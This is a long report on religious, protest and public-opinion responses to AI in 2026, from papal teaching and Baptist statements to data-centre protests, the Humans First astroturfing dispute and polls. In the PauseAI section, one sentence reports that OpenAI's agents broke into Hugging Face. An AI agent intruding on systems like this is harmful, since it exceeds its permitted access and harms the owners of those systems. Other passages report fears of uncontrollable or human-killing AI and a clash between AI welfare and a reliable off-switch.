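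Leo says AI must be "disarmed", meaning "freed from logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". He fears that automation makes choices about killing in war impersonal. He wants effective, informed and responsible human control over every decision about life, freedom and the use of force. That would forbid much more than the Declaration's ban on AI control of weapons of mass destruction. Requiring informed control would also stop officers from approving targets faster than anyone could examine them. Leo urged the governments due to meet in Geneva in November to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. They agreed to start drafting rules but left open whether the rules would be binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

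Leo's answer to transhumanism, which Bannon's circle also attacks, is theological. The encyclical opens by contrasting the Tower of Babel, which people built to reach heaven, with the rebuilding of Jerusalem's walls, in which everyone had a share. It ends with the Incarnation, the Christian belief that God became human. Christians who believe that God accepted a body that could tire and die have a reason not to see those limits as mere defects. Leo places human greatness in freedom, love and grace instead of technical power. He objects to the wish to surpass humanity, but not to medicine. He told the launch audience that scientists he had listened to were working on technologies that could relieve immense suffering, and said, "Let's not fear artificial intelligence."

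### The evangelical line

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, took up AI well before the populists did. In 2019 its public policy arm, the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. The signatories said that people should never assign human worth or moral agency to technology, and that they should not use AI as a reason to pursue lives of pure leisure, even if society became rich enough to allow it.

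In June 2023 delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting adopted a resolution to approach AI with hope "rather than uncritical embrace or fearful rejection", according to Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*. They acknowledged that AI offered "unprecedented opportunities" and asked its users not to deceive others for unjust gain or "the accumulation of power". They argued that people are special because God made them in his image, so a machine that reasons better than they do doesn't threaten their status, as it would if reasoning were what made them special.

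Two other evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, sent Trump an open letter about AI in May 2025. Rodriguez was president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, and Moore signed the superintelligence statement five months later. They wanted tools that cure diseases to be developed quickly, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", according to Perrigo in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. They suggested that Trump convene an ethics council. They also told him that America had to win the AI race and that they believed Divine Providence had made him the world's leader.

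Whether these positions are compatible depends on what the race is for. A country can try to lead in medical AI while refusing to build systems that nobody can control. But Perrigo notes that Trump had embraced a race with China to artificial general intelligence, which is very close to what Moore and Rodriguez warned against. They avoided telling the president that he would have to give up that race.

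The most recent Southern Baptist text is much less political. The *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026) comes from Lifeway, the denomination's publisher. Pastors and professors met to draft it in April, and the presidents of the denomination's seminaries and other bodies backed it. The statement allows ministers to use AI for research or editing when they prepare sermons, if they are open about it and check the results, but it calls passing off a machine's work as one's own an abdication of responsibility. It also says that AI should never replace counselling or mentoring, and that pastors should be very careful about typing a parishioner's troubles into a chatbot.

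The statement also argues that technology "disciples" its users, that is, trains their habits and desires whether or not they notice. A pastor who lets a chatbot draft every sermon might preach nothing false but gradually lose the habit of study. This worry is plausible, but it leads to advice for pastors rather than to a policy. The statement makes no demands of Congress or the AI companies, so it is good evidence that Southern Baptist leaders are cautious about AI but hardly any evidence that they want to restrain Silicon Valley.

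### Other traditions

In March 2024 leaders of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints gave its employees *Guiding Principles for the Church's Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They promised to use AI to support people's connection with God, never to replace it, and to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. The church's genealogy service, FamilySearch, already uses AI to read handwritten records. Like the Baptists in Brentwood, the Latter-day Saint leaders were setting rules for themselves, which they can enforce.

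In 2019 the law committee of Conservative Judaism, a branch between Orthodox and Reform, approved Rabbi Daniel Nevins's *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, which applies Jewish religious law (halakhah) to AI. Nevins considered whether people are responsible for work their machines do on the Sabbath, whether autonomous weapons may decide to kill, and whether a robot could perform a religious duty. He concluded that people remain responsible for what machines do, and did not accept a robot as a substitute for a person who owes the duty.

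In 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, published the *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, with Microsoft and IBM among the first signatories. Jewish and Muslim leaders, including the Islamic scholar Abdallah bin Bayyah, signed in January 2023, and Buddhist, Hindu, Sikh and Shinto representatives signed at Hiroshima in 2024. The Call's principles include transparency, accountability, reliability and privacy. They are so general that it was easy for many groups to sign, and signing gave outsiders no power to check whether a company kept to them.

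### The case against AI personhood

In an address to AI researchers in the Vatican on 30 October 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Leo rejected proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood, which the Declaration would also deny them. Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are 'tools, not persons'* quotes him in English as saying, "Machines are tools, not persons."

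As part of his case, the pope quoted his encyclical, saying that AI systems have no experiences and no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from within what love or responsibility mean. He also argued that if the law treated an AI system as a person, victims might have to confront "a faceless entity" while the people who built it avoided responsibility. *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, from the Catholic newsletter Letters from Leo, which campaigns for the pope's positions, connects this argument with Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI over her son's death and met the pope in November 2025.

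The argument about responsibility is the more useful one for lawmakers, because it would hold even if machines could feel. It isn't decisive, however, since companies are already legal persons and courts can still punish their directors. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would be liable for damage. With a fund behind the robot, a victim could in principle claim compensation without proving which engineer had made the mistake. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year, and the Commission did not adopt the idea. Compulsory insurance would give victims the same advantage while the robot remained property, so they would lose very little under Leo's position.

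People who take AI welfare seriously mostly dispute the claim about experience. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, or capable enough as agents to matter morally. They don't claim that any system is conscious now, but they note that experts disagree about what consciousness requires and that several serious theories don't require a living body. They argue that if there is a fair chance that a system can suffer, its makers should at least look for signs of suffering and plan what to do if they find them.

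Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads a team that studies the inner workings of AI models, had raised this doubt in front of Leo at the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas*. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* (Olah, 2026), he said his researchers had found internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He did not know what that meant but thought it warranted "ongoing discernment". The word "functionally" is important because a state that makes a model behave as a frightened person would is not necessarily a feeling. A model that learned from human writing would probably acquire such states whether or not it felt anything, so Olah's findings are weak evidence that AI systems have feelings. But Leo stated as fact that they don't, and nobody has a test that would show this.

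Much of this disagreement would disappear if both sides separated welfare from personhood. The law can punish someone for torturing a dog without letting the dog own property or holding it responsible for biting a child. Catholic teaching already makes a similar distinction. The Catechism, the Church's official summary of its beliefs, says it is "contrary to human dignity" to make animals suffer needlessly, which protects animals without giving them rights. Leo could accept a rule against cruelty to machines on the same ground, if he thought that being cruel to something that pleads like a person corrupts whoever does it. The conflict over control is harder to resolve, because operators have a reason to hesitate if switching off a system might harm it, and people who demand a reliable off-switch do not want them to hesitate.

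Religious traditions also differ from one another. In the Talmud, the central text of rabbinic law, a sage creates a man by mystical means and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, receives no answer and returns him to dust. Centuries later, Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi ruled that such a creature, called a golem, could not count towards the ten men that communal prayer requires. His ruling supports Leo's conclusion, but Rabbi Zeira recognised the creature by its failure to answer, and that test would not identify a chatbot.

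Buddhists do not usually believe in a soul that God gives only to humans, and their moral concern extends to all sentient beings. In *Gentle Bridges* (1992), a record of conversations with scientists, the Dalai Lama did not rule out that a stream of consciousness might one day enter a computer, if the machine became a suitable physical basis for it. On this view, whether a machine could be sentient is at least partly a factual question, which believers cannot yet answer.

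### Dignity, survival and wages

Most religious critics would object to people leaving their moral decisions, friendships and prayers to machines, even if AI proved safe and everyone received a generous income. Those two conditions would resolve much of what safety researchers and unions complain about. At the October meeting the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that leading developers admit a high chance that superhuman machines would kill everyone, according to 24 Chasa's *Ватиканът събра водещи световни експерти по изкуствен интелект*. None of the five points in Leo's address that day was about extinction. The closest he came was saying that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one that nobody can adequately predict or control.

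The religious argument also divides believers over work. The AFL-CIO's leaders tie dignity to work, but the Brentwood drafters write that a person's value "does not come from the things we do or contribute", so losing a job does not lessen it. A Baptist who follows the Brentwood reasoning can sympathise with a clerk who was replaced by software and still see no reason to ban the software. The Catholic position lies between the two, holding that people have full dignity without work but that most need it to flourish.

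Appeals to dignity, like Bannon's argument for a ban, don't depend on the chance of extinction, but they seldom settle particular cases. If a care home gave a lonely widow a companion robot, one priest could call it an insult to her dignity and another could call it a kindness. Leo seems aware of the problem. He said that people already know many of the ethical principles and that the most urgent need is for institutions that can put them into practice.

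### Clergy and AI companies

The Vatican's contacts with Silicon Valley go back nearly a decade, to the "Minerva Dialogues" that brought churchmen together with executives from companies such as Google and LinkedIn, according to the US Conference of Catholic Bishops' *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. Anthropic has since become the most active company. In spring 2026 it invited 15 Catholic and Protestant representatives and academics to San Francisco for two days. InfoCom's *Συμβουλευτική υποστήριξη από χριστιανούς ηγέτες ζήτησε η Anthropic* (2026) reported that they discussed how its chatbot, Claude, should respond to grieving users and whether it could be a "child of God".

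In May, Anthropic and OpenAI sent people to a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in New York. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing nonprofit Humane Intelligence, called such talks "at best a distraction" from regulation and power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice*. Brian Boyd of the Future of Life Institute saw "some aspect of PR" in them. Turkmenistan Live's *Anthropic обсудила этику ИИ с представителями мировых религий* (2026) notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed how the consultations might change Claude.

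The companies and the clergy may want different things from these meetings. Sam Altman said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views (quoted in Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong*, 2026). A rabbi or an imam does not think moral truth is an average, and a small tradition would have almost no effect on one.

Inviting Olah to the encyclical's launch was riskier for the Vatican than holding a roundtable. PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* notes that Anthropic was then in a legal battle with the Trump administration, and a place beside the pope was valuable to the company. Olah told the audience that every leading laboratory, including his own, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, and that it needs critics whom those incentives cannot influence. The danger is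 that such critics become less critical once the companies start inviting them in.

Leo shows little sign of having softened. The encyclical calls for strong regulation, and five months after sharing a platform with Olah he dismissed the idea that machines might have feelings. The Future of Life Institute probably has at least as much access to religious leaders as Anthropic. It gave journalists the Moore and Rodriguez letter, and it co-sponsored the October meeting, according to Mint's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework*. But Leo kept to his own subjects there, so he doesn't appear to have adopted the institute's priorities either.

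### Whom the clergy speak for

Churches can reach people no AI campaign could. The Catholic Church has about 1.4 billion members, and the Southern Baptists have more than 12 million. Their congregations already meet every week, and many include both Republicans and Democrats. Churches are also large employers and customers. Catholic hospitals care for about one in seven American hospital patients. Giving a nurse like Melissa Beebe the right to overrule a sepsis alert would be better evidence of religious influence than another declaration, and the hospitals' owners could do it without waiting for Congress or a union contract.

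Leo has also lobbied politicians directly. In August 2026 he told a network of Catholic legislators that their task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely" (Vatican, 2026). Some powerful Christians reject his guidance. Letters from Leo reports that the investor Peter Thiel, who describes himself as a Christian, said in June that the pope was "working for the Chinese Communists".

Ordinary members often disagree with their leaders too. The Catholic Church condemns abortion, but the Pew Research Center found in 2024 that about six in ten American Catholics thought it should be legal in all or most cases. The closest precedent for an encyclical on technology is *Laudato Si'*, in which Pope Francis wrote about climate change in 2015. Nan Li and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after it appeared, and reported in 2016 that knowing about it was associated with more concern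 about the climate among liberals and less among conservatives, with no increase overall. Conservative Catholics who knew of it also found the pope less credible on the subject. AI does not yet divide Americans by party as climate change does, so Leo may do better than Francis, particularly if Republicans and Democrats both remain worried about it.

Southern Baptist delegates vote on their resolutions, so they have a better claim than a pope to speak for their members. But the resolutions don't bind individual Baptist churches, which govern themselves. A Lifeway survey found that 61 per cent of American Protestant churchgoers were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, but some of them may be worried about computer-written sermons and have no opinion on superintelligence.

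Catholics also have considerable freedom to disagree about policy. Leo writes in *Magnifica Humanitas* that on very specific questions the Church does not claim to offer a definitive opinion and welcomes honest debate among experts. A Catholic senator could therefore accept everything he teaches about dignity and still vote against a ban on superintelligence if she believed the ban would not work.

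## Protests, organisers and money

Unions and churches already had members when they took up AI, but the protest groups had to recruit theirs. Some people joined after learning that a company wanted to build a data centre nearby. Others read alarming news about AI itself and joined a march past AI companies' offices.

### Neighbours against data centres

Renee Spaziani helped organise a protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, in July 2026 after twice seeing a call to protest on Facebook. She told Transformer, for its article *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, that she belongs to neither the right nor the left. She said CoreWeave, which wants to build a data centre in Kenilworth, had done a wonderful job of bringing different kinds of people together against it.

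Neighbours' first complaints are usually practical. In Imperial County, a desert region of California, Ivan DelSol led a protest against a project that could use 260 million gallons of Colorado River water a year, according to Reuters' *Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states* (2026). The industry replies that it uses less water than many other businesses. Neighbours also complain about electricity bills, because a power company that builds new lines for a data centre may spread the cost over all its customers.

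Secrecy makes these complaints worse. In *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked*, the conservative campaign group Humans First objects to backroom deals, nondisclosure agreements and shell companies. Developers have an ordinary commercial reason to buy land through shell companies, because farmers who knew that Amazon was the buyer would ask for more money. But residents then learn about the project late, from officials who have promised not to discuss it, and people who might have accepted the building become angry about the secrecy. Humans First also wants to stop the use of eminent domain, the government's power to force owners to sell land, for technology companies.

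Established local groups have grown too. Action to Protect Rural Scotland is a century-old charity better known for defending green belt land. Its supporter list grew from 400 to 4,000 as developers planned at least 21 data centres in Scotland, according to a newspaper report republished by Formosa Deportiva. The charity's director, Kat Jones, calls the effort "a campaign of nerds" because supporters study cooling systems and file freedom of information requests.

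The research firm Data Center Watch counted 833 active groups opposing data centres in 49 American states at the end of March 2026, up from 396 three months earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that at least 75 projects, worth more than $130 billion, were delayed or cancelled in those three months. These figures are strong evidence of widespread opposition but weaker evidence of its effect, because a delay may last a few weeks, and a developer who applies in three counties and builds in one can add two cancellations to the count.

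In Box Elder County, Utah, the investor Kevin O'Leary scaled back a very large data centre project, and the county adopted a 180-day moratorium. Residents sued after the county attorney rejected their application for a referendum, according to Fox 13's *Data Center Revolt bus tour stops in Box Elder County*. County officials answer to relatively few voters, so a determined group of neighbours can have a lot of influence.

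Not all the protesters want to stop construction. Common Dreams' *'Halt the Out-of-Control Tech Oligarchs'* describes 19 events in Washington state where hundreds of people demanded a statewide moratorium. Evan Sutton, one of the organisers, argued that Seattle's moratorium might push developers into the unincorporated parts of its county, and that a county moratorium would then push them elsewhere in the state. Humans First opposes a national moratorium, and its chair, Amy Kremer, also rejects state ones like New York's. She wants companies to disclose their plans and residents to have a say. A company could satisfy Kremer, but not Sutton, by offering a town better terms.

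### Marches against AI

PauseAI, founded in 2023, has branches in 17 countries and grows fastest after bad news about AI. Volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and reached 681 in the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, according to Formosa Deportiva. Signing up takes little effort, so these numbers show interest more than commitment. Joseph Miller, who suspended his doctorate at Oxford to run PauseAI UK, found that people he met while leafleting in Brixton worried about schools and sloppy office work, though young people mentioned "killing everyone" more often.

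Pull the Plug is newer and starts from present harms. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set it up at the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*. It has about 300 members, mostly aged between 20 and 40. A few of them interrupted a London industry dinner in the autumn to shout at an Nvidia executive. Another member climbed on a chair at an AI conference and gave a speech that received 153,000 likes on Instagram.

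PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug marched together through King's Cross in London on 28 February 2026, in equal numbers according to PauseAI UK's own review, *One year of PauseAI UK*. PauseAI (2026) reports that people affected by AI systems gave testimonies. One speaker, Rachael Kent, had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices and hardly mentioned AI. A picture-book illustrator carried a flag calling AI "the thief of everything". Miller wrote beforehand that he liked working with Pull the Plug but had kept separate sign-up pages and demands to keep PauseAI's message on the risks of future AI. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer described the mood as a "collective intake of breath".

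In San Francisco on 21 March, a group called Stop the AI Race went from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI. Campbell (2026) reported in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* that the group wanted each chief executive to commit publicly to pause development of more advanced systems if the other leading laboratories did too. This condition addresses the companies' complaint that none of them can slow down alone, and an executive who doubts that rivals will agree risks almost nothing by accepting it. Academics and former laboratory employees took part, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026).

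Later protests in San Francisco had different demands. In July, marchers went from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Hundreds protest at Open AI, Anthropic offices in San Francisco*). In September, a smaller group gathered outside a business software conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). Soon afterwards, protesters outside OpenAI's own conference objected to surveillance, autonomous weapons and the city's rents (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *At the epicenter of AI*).

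The London march of 5 December brought both kinds of protester together. More than 30 organisations supported it, including Amnesty International UK, according to LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026). A News reported that data centre campaigners travelled from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff.

### How many people came

| Protest | Reporters' counts | Organisers' or supporters' counts |
|---|---|---|
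| London, 28 February | About 300 at its peak (Transformer) | About 300 (*One year of PauseAI UK*); 500 over the day (Pull the Plug); "thousands" (Extinction Rebellion UK volunteer) |
| San Francisco, 21 March | "Dozens" (Campbell); nearly 200 (Tech Newsday) | None published |
| San Francisco, 11 July | Hundreds (Hunter) | None published |
| San Francisco, 17 September | About two dozen (Torrez) | None published |
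| London, 21 November | "Hundreds" (Yeni Şafak); roughly 1,000 (ETV Bharat) | None published |
| London, 5 December | Hundreds (LaPresse, A News) | "One of the largest" anti-AI protests ever |

Organisers did not exaggerate much in February. PauseAI's figure matches the reporter's, and Pull the Plug's 500 includes people who came only to the discussion afterwards. The volunteer's "thousands" is not credible, because even the organisers claimed far fewer. The November figure of 1,000 is less certain, because ETV Bharat doesn't give a source for it.

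The London marches have grown quickly since the summer of 2025, when a PauseAI protest there attracted only a few dozen people, but they are still tiny for a city where the biggest demonstrations draw hundreds of thousands. Several hundred people also gathered in Stockholm, where the memory champion Jonas von Essen was one of the organisers, according to Omni's *Hundratals demonstrerar*.

Turnout is harder to count for the protests against data centres that Humans First coordinated on 18 July. In June the group had planned rallies in at least 13 places, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). The final number was 142 in 42 states, including 18 in Texas. The group's spokesman, Chris Barron, had no national turnout figure but said it was "thrilled with the turnout". Local organisers told Reuters that turnout was lower than expected in some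 rural areas and big cities.

About a dozen people protested in Atlanta, another dozen in Tyler, Texas, about 50 in Imperial County and just over 30 in Kenilworth. That is an average of about 26, which would make roughly 3,700 people across all 142 places. Reporters did not choose these four places at random, so the true total could easily be two or three times larger. Kremer compares the protests to the early Tea Party, whose tax-day rallies in April 2009 drew more than 300,000 people by the statistician Nate Silver's estimate. These protests were far smaller, but 142 places is a wide spread for a first attempt, and a dozen people can have more influence at a county planning meeting than on an Atlanta pavement.

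### Citizens' assemblies

Pull the Plug wants the British government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out what they decide. Organisers usually choose members by lot so that they resemble the population. Members hear from experts, discuss the evidence and vote on recommendations. Ireland held an assembly with 99 citizens before the 2018 referendum that led to legal abortion. France's climate convention of 2019 and 2020 explains why Pull the Plug insists on binding decisions. President Macron promised to pass on its 150 members' proposals unfiltered, then weakened or rejected many.

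An assembly has advantages over Parliament. Its members need no campaign donations, companies can't spend years cultivating people chosen by lottery, and members have time to learn a difficult subject. However, whoever picks the expert witnesses has great influence, and many AI experts work for either the companies or the groups that want to stop them. A binding assembly would also let perhaps a hundred unelected people overrule elected ones, and it couldn't directly control a laboratory in California.

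Binding assemblies are riskier for PauseAI than for Pull the Plug, because PauseAI already knows which result it wants, while Pull the Plug is asking for a procedure. The February coalition demanded both binding assemblies and a global pause in frontier research, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). If an assembly heard from doctors who wanted better AI and voted against a pause, the coalition would have to decide which demand mattered more.

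There was little sign of popular demand for a citizens' assembly on AI before the marches. A petition for one closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*. Petitions need 10,000 to get a government reply. Academics have been more receptive. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report based on a day of discussion among 99 people. Pull the Plug has said it will set up its own assembly if ministers refuse, but the result would carry less weight because campaigners would control the invitations and the witnesses.

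### The history of Humans First

In the summer of 2025 Joe Allen, the former *War Room* contributor, began discussing a new organisation with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety. In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, filed papers in California to create the organisation that became Humans First. The centre also gave it a start-up loan.

The centre's staff asked others in AI safety who could lead the conservative side. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, recommended Kremer. She had founded Women for Trump, chaired a group that ran the Tea Party Express bus tours, and helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. She did not take part in the attack. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had organised events for Kamala Harris, led the progressive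 side.

Humans First launched in March as a nonpartisan group. It visited four Florida cities in its first week, Spitfire News reported, and then drew about 75 people to a church in Manhattan. Its main campaign asked politicians to refuse money from AI companies. During the Manhattan meeting, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, shared an article on X that accused the group of deceiving conservatives. His post received more than 21 million views, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

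A month after that meeting the group relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" under Kremer. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the left and right "operate in completely different ways". Transformer reports that the accusations also played a significant part. Allen left because he wanted to stay nonpartisan, and McCoy also left. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking Trump to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release. By June the group had turned to data centres.

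On 12 September Kremer's group set out from Texas on a "Data Center Revolt" bus tour. Brigham City, Utah, was its 29th stop, according to KSL's *'Data Center Revolt' tour stops in Brigham City*. The tour finished outside AI companies' offices in San Francisco after more than 8,000 miles, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported. Tom Gaitens, an adviser, called data centres "an apolitical issue, because every one of us drinks water", according to Boise State Public Radio's *Conservative group calls for transparency, local input on data centers* (2026). Kylie Jane Kremer, Amy's daughter and also an adviser, told Fox 13 in Utah, "We are an AI safety company; that's actually how we started." Anger about water and land seems to be bringing the group an audience for a safety agenda it already had.

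### The astroturfing charge

Astroturfing means making a campaign run or funded from above look as if ordinary people started it. The Dossier accused Humans First of this in March, arguing that effective altruists needed a group to promote AI regulation to conservatives who distrusted them. On 23 July Fox News published a longer accusation by Schmad (2026) about the 18 July protests. According to the Fox summary in Instapundit's *ASTROTURF ALL THE WAY DOWN*, the organisers included an Illinois Green Party chapter and a Georgia group founded to resist Trump's agenda, and one featured speaker belonged to the Party for Socialism and Liberation. Fox also cited the loan and the names on the founding papers.

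Kremer had already rejected the charge in May. She said she joined after the group separated from the centre, that the group had taken nothing from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who finances much of effective altruism, and that she did not know him. After the protests she told Transformer, "I am not for sale." She also said the group had not yet repaid the loan, but would not say how large the loan was.

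Even if Kremer is right about Moskovitz, he may still owe money to an organisation that Moskovitz helped to fund. Moskovitz's foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, gave the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million between late 2022 and early 2024. The foundation is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this and is the best source on the group's history. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes the Dossier, is a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, an advocacy group that wants fast AI development. Readers have reason to check both Transformer's and the Dossier's accounts, but the two agree on the centre's role.

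Fox's evidence about left-wing organisers weakens the claim that the protests were conservative, but it doesn't show that they were fake. Green Party members who oppose a data centre are ordinary opponents, and their presence makes it less likely that a few wealthy donors invented the anger. Humans First had invited local groups to register their own events, and in Kenilworth almost nobody Transformer interviewed knew much about Humans First beyond its name. A Republican consultant's claim that the group had used AI to generate pictures of protesters also appears to be wrong.

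### Applying the same test to everyone

A fair test of authenticity asks who started a group, who pays for it, who decides what it does and who turns up.

| Group | Who started it | Who pays | Who decides | Who turns up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans First | AI safety staff and Allen | A loan from the Center for AI Safety; other donors unknown | Kremer and her advisers | Mostly existing local opponents |
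| PauseAI UK | AI safety campaigners | Donors, through public appeals | Its director and staff | Volunteers, a few hundred at marches |
| Pull the Plug | A film editor and a climate organiser | Public donations and an anonymous AI industry worker | Its organisers | Members and allied groups |
| Future of Life Institute campaign | The institute | The institute's own funds | The institute | Nobody needs to |
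| Leading the Future | Technology investors and executives | The same people and companies | Its staff | Nobody needs to |
| Public First Action | Two former congressmen | Anthropic and partly undisclosed donors | Its staff | Nobody needs to |

Judged as a grassroots movement, Humans First fails on its origins but does fairly well on who turns up. Jeremy Ornstein, one of its organisers, told NBC News about the loan early on, in March, which makes outright deception hard to prove. But calling itself a "grassroots conservative organization" leaves out how it began. Publishing the size of the loan and a list of large donors would answer much of the criticism.

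The Future of Life Institute's advertising campaign, worth up to $8 million, was entirely top-down. The institute is rich largely because Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency that it valued at about $665 million in 2021. A wealthy nonprofit that buys advertisements under its own name is lobbying, not astroturfing. Paid videos are more questionable, because viewers can judge them properly only if the influencer says who paid. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that safety groups have backed influencers who make videos about AI.

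Pull the Plug does worst on disclosing its funding. Its website, *Let People Control AI*, attributes the group's founding to "a small group of ordinary people" and asks the public for donations. But its organisers acknowledge an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry. The donor may only be afraid of losing a job, but members who shout at Nvidia executives can't tell whether their backer works for a competitor. The group could withhold the donor's name and still publish the donor's employer and how much of its budget the donor provides.

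PauseAI UK looks the least artificial. It once appealed for help because it had only about three months of running costs covered, which would be odd if it were secretly a front for rich backers. But it does depend on a small network of AI safety donors. Sapiens First, a newer group, asked donors to cover nine months of costs for the first phase of a plan that starts in a few cities, spreads to several states and ends with action by Congress. Its founders are open about planning a popular movement through a grant application.

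The industry's groups don't need to draw crowds. Leading the Future, a super PAC, is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI company Perplexity, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025). Super PACs must report their donors, so the public can see whose interests it serves. Its advocacy arm is less transparent because nonprofits of that kind generally don't have to name their donors. The Data Center Coalition is an ordinary trade association and presents itself as one.

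Public First Action, which supports AI regulation, uses the same kind of nonprofit as Leading the Future. It had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The newsletter *The Influence Machine* reports that at least $5.5 million of the money Public First Action passed to super PACs came from donors it had not named. Objections to secret money in Leading the Future's advocacy arm therefore apply to Public First Action too.

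Where money comes from matters less than whether it changes what people say. Mike Watson of the Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, wrote in 2021 that there is nothing inherently wrong with conservative groups taking liberal money, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. He worried about groups that moved left after taking it. Allen held his opinions long before the loan. Kremer is harder to judge, because safety groups recruited her for her organising skill, but she says reports of chatbots manipulating children drew her in. Her refusal to support moratoriums suggests she isn't simply following the people outside her door, and her turn to data centres suggests she isn't simply following the centre.

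### Violence

In April 2026, someone attacked Sam Altman's home and OpenAI's offices. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, whose public defenders said he had been acutely mentally ill, KQED reported. The same month, an attacker targeted the home of an Indianapolis politician over data centre plans. Vandals later damaged Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and anarchist or far-left groups claimed attacks on infrastructure in France and Germany. The developer in Box Elder County said local ranchers and officials had received threats.

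These incidents are few compared with the hundreds of peaceful groups, and no evidence connects the main organisations to the violence. But Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at Leiden University, expects anti-AI violence to become more prominent if governments ignore demands for accountability.

Pull the Plug and Stop AI, a small American group that blocked OpenAI's doors, both call themselves non-violent. In August a court jailed Wynd Kaufmyn for blocking the company's entrance, probably making her the first anti-AI protester to go to prison for direct action. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, calls even peaceful disruption of that kind "extremely counterproductive" because he fears the companies would use it to call the whole movement criminal. Some of the companies' allies already attack the movement without that pretext. Nathan Leamer, who helps to lead Leading the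 Future's advocacy arm, has compared Kremer to the officer who led the storming of the Bastille.

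## What opinion polls show

About half of American adults tell pollsters that AI worries them more than it excites them, though marches against AI in big cities draw only a few hundred people.

Six polls from 2026 outline public opinion on AI. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked about AI in daily life since 2021. NBC News (2026) asked voters to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, and Gallup (2026) asked about data centres. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI* (2026) reports a poll on jobs by the research firm Ipsos. The two newest polls are from the autumn. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes one by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers the other, which Ipsos ran for ABC News and the Washington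 Post.

| Poll | Date and sample | Question, shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | 27 Feb–3 March; 1,000 registered voters | Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks, or the reverse? | Risks 57%, benefits 34% |
| Gallup | 2–18 March; 1,000 adults | Do you favour or oppose an AI data centre in your area? | Oppose 71%, favour 27% |
| Reuters | Early June; 4,531 adults | Do you worry that AI could put someone in your household out of work? | Yes 53%, no 37% |
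| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June; 3,488 adults | Does growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | Concerned 52%, excited 9%, equally both 37% |
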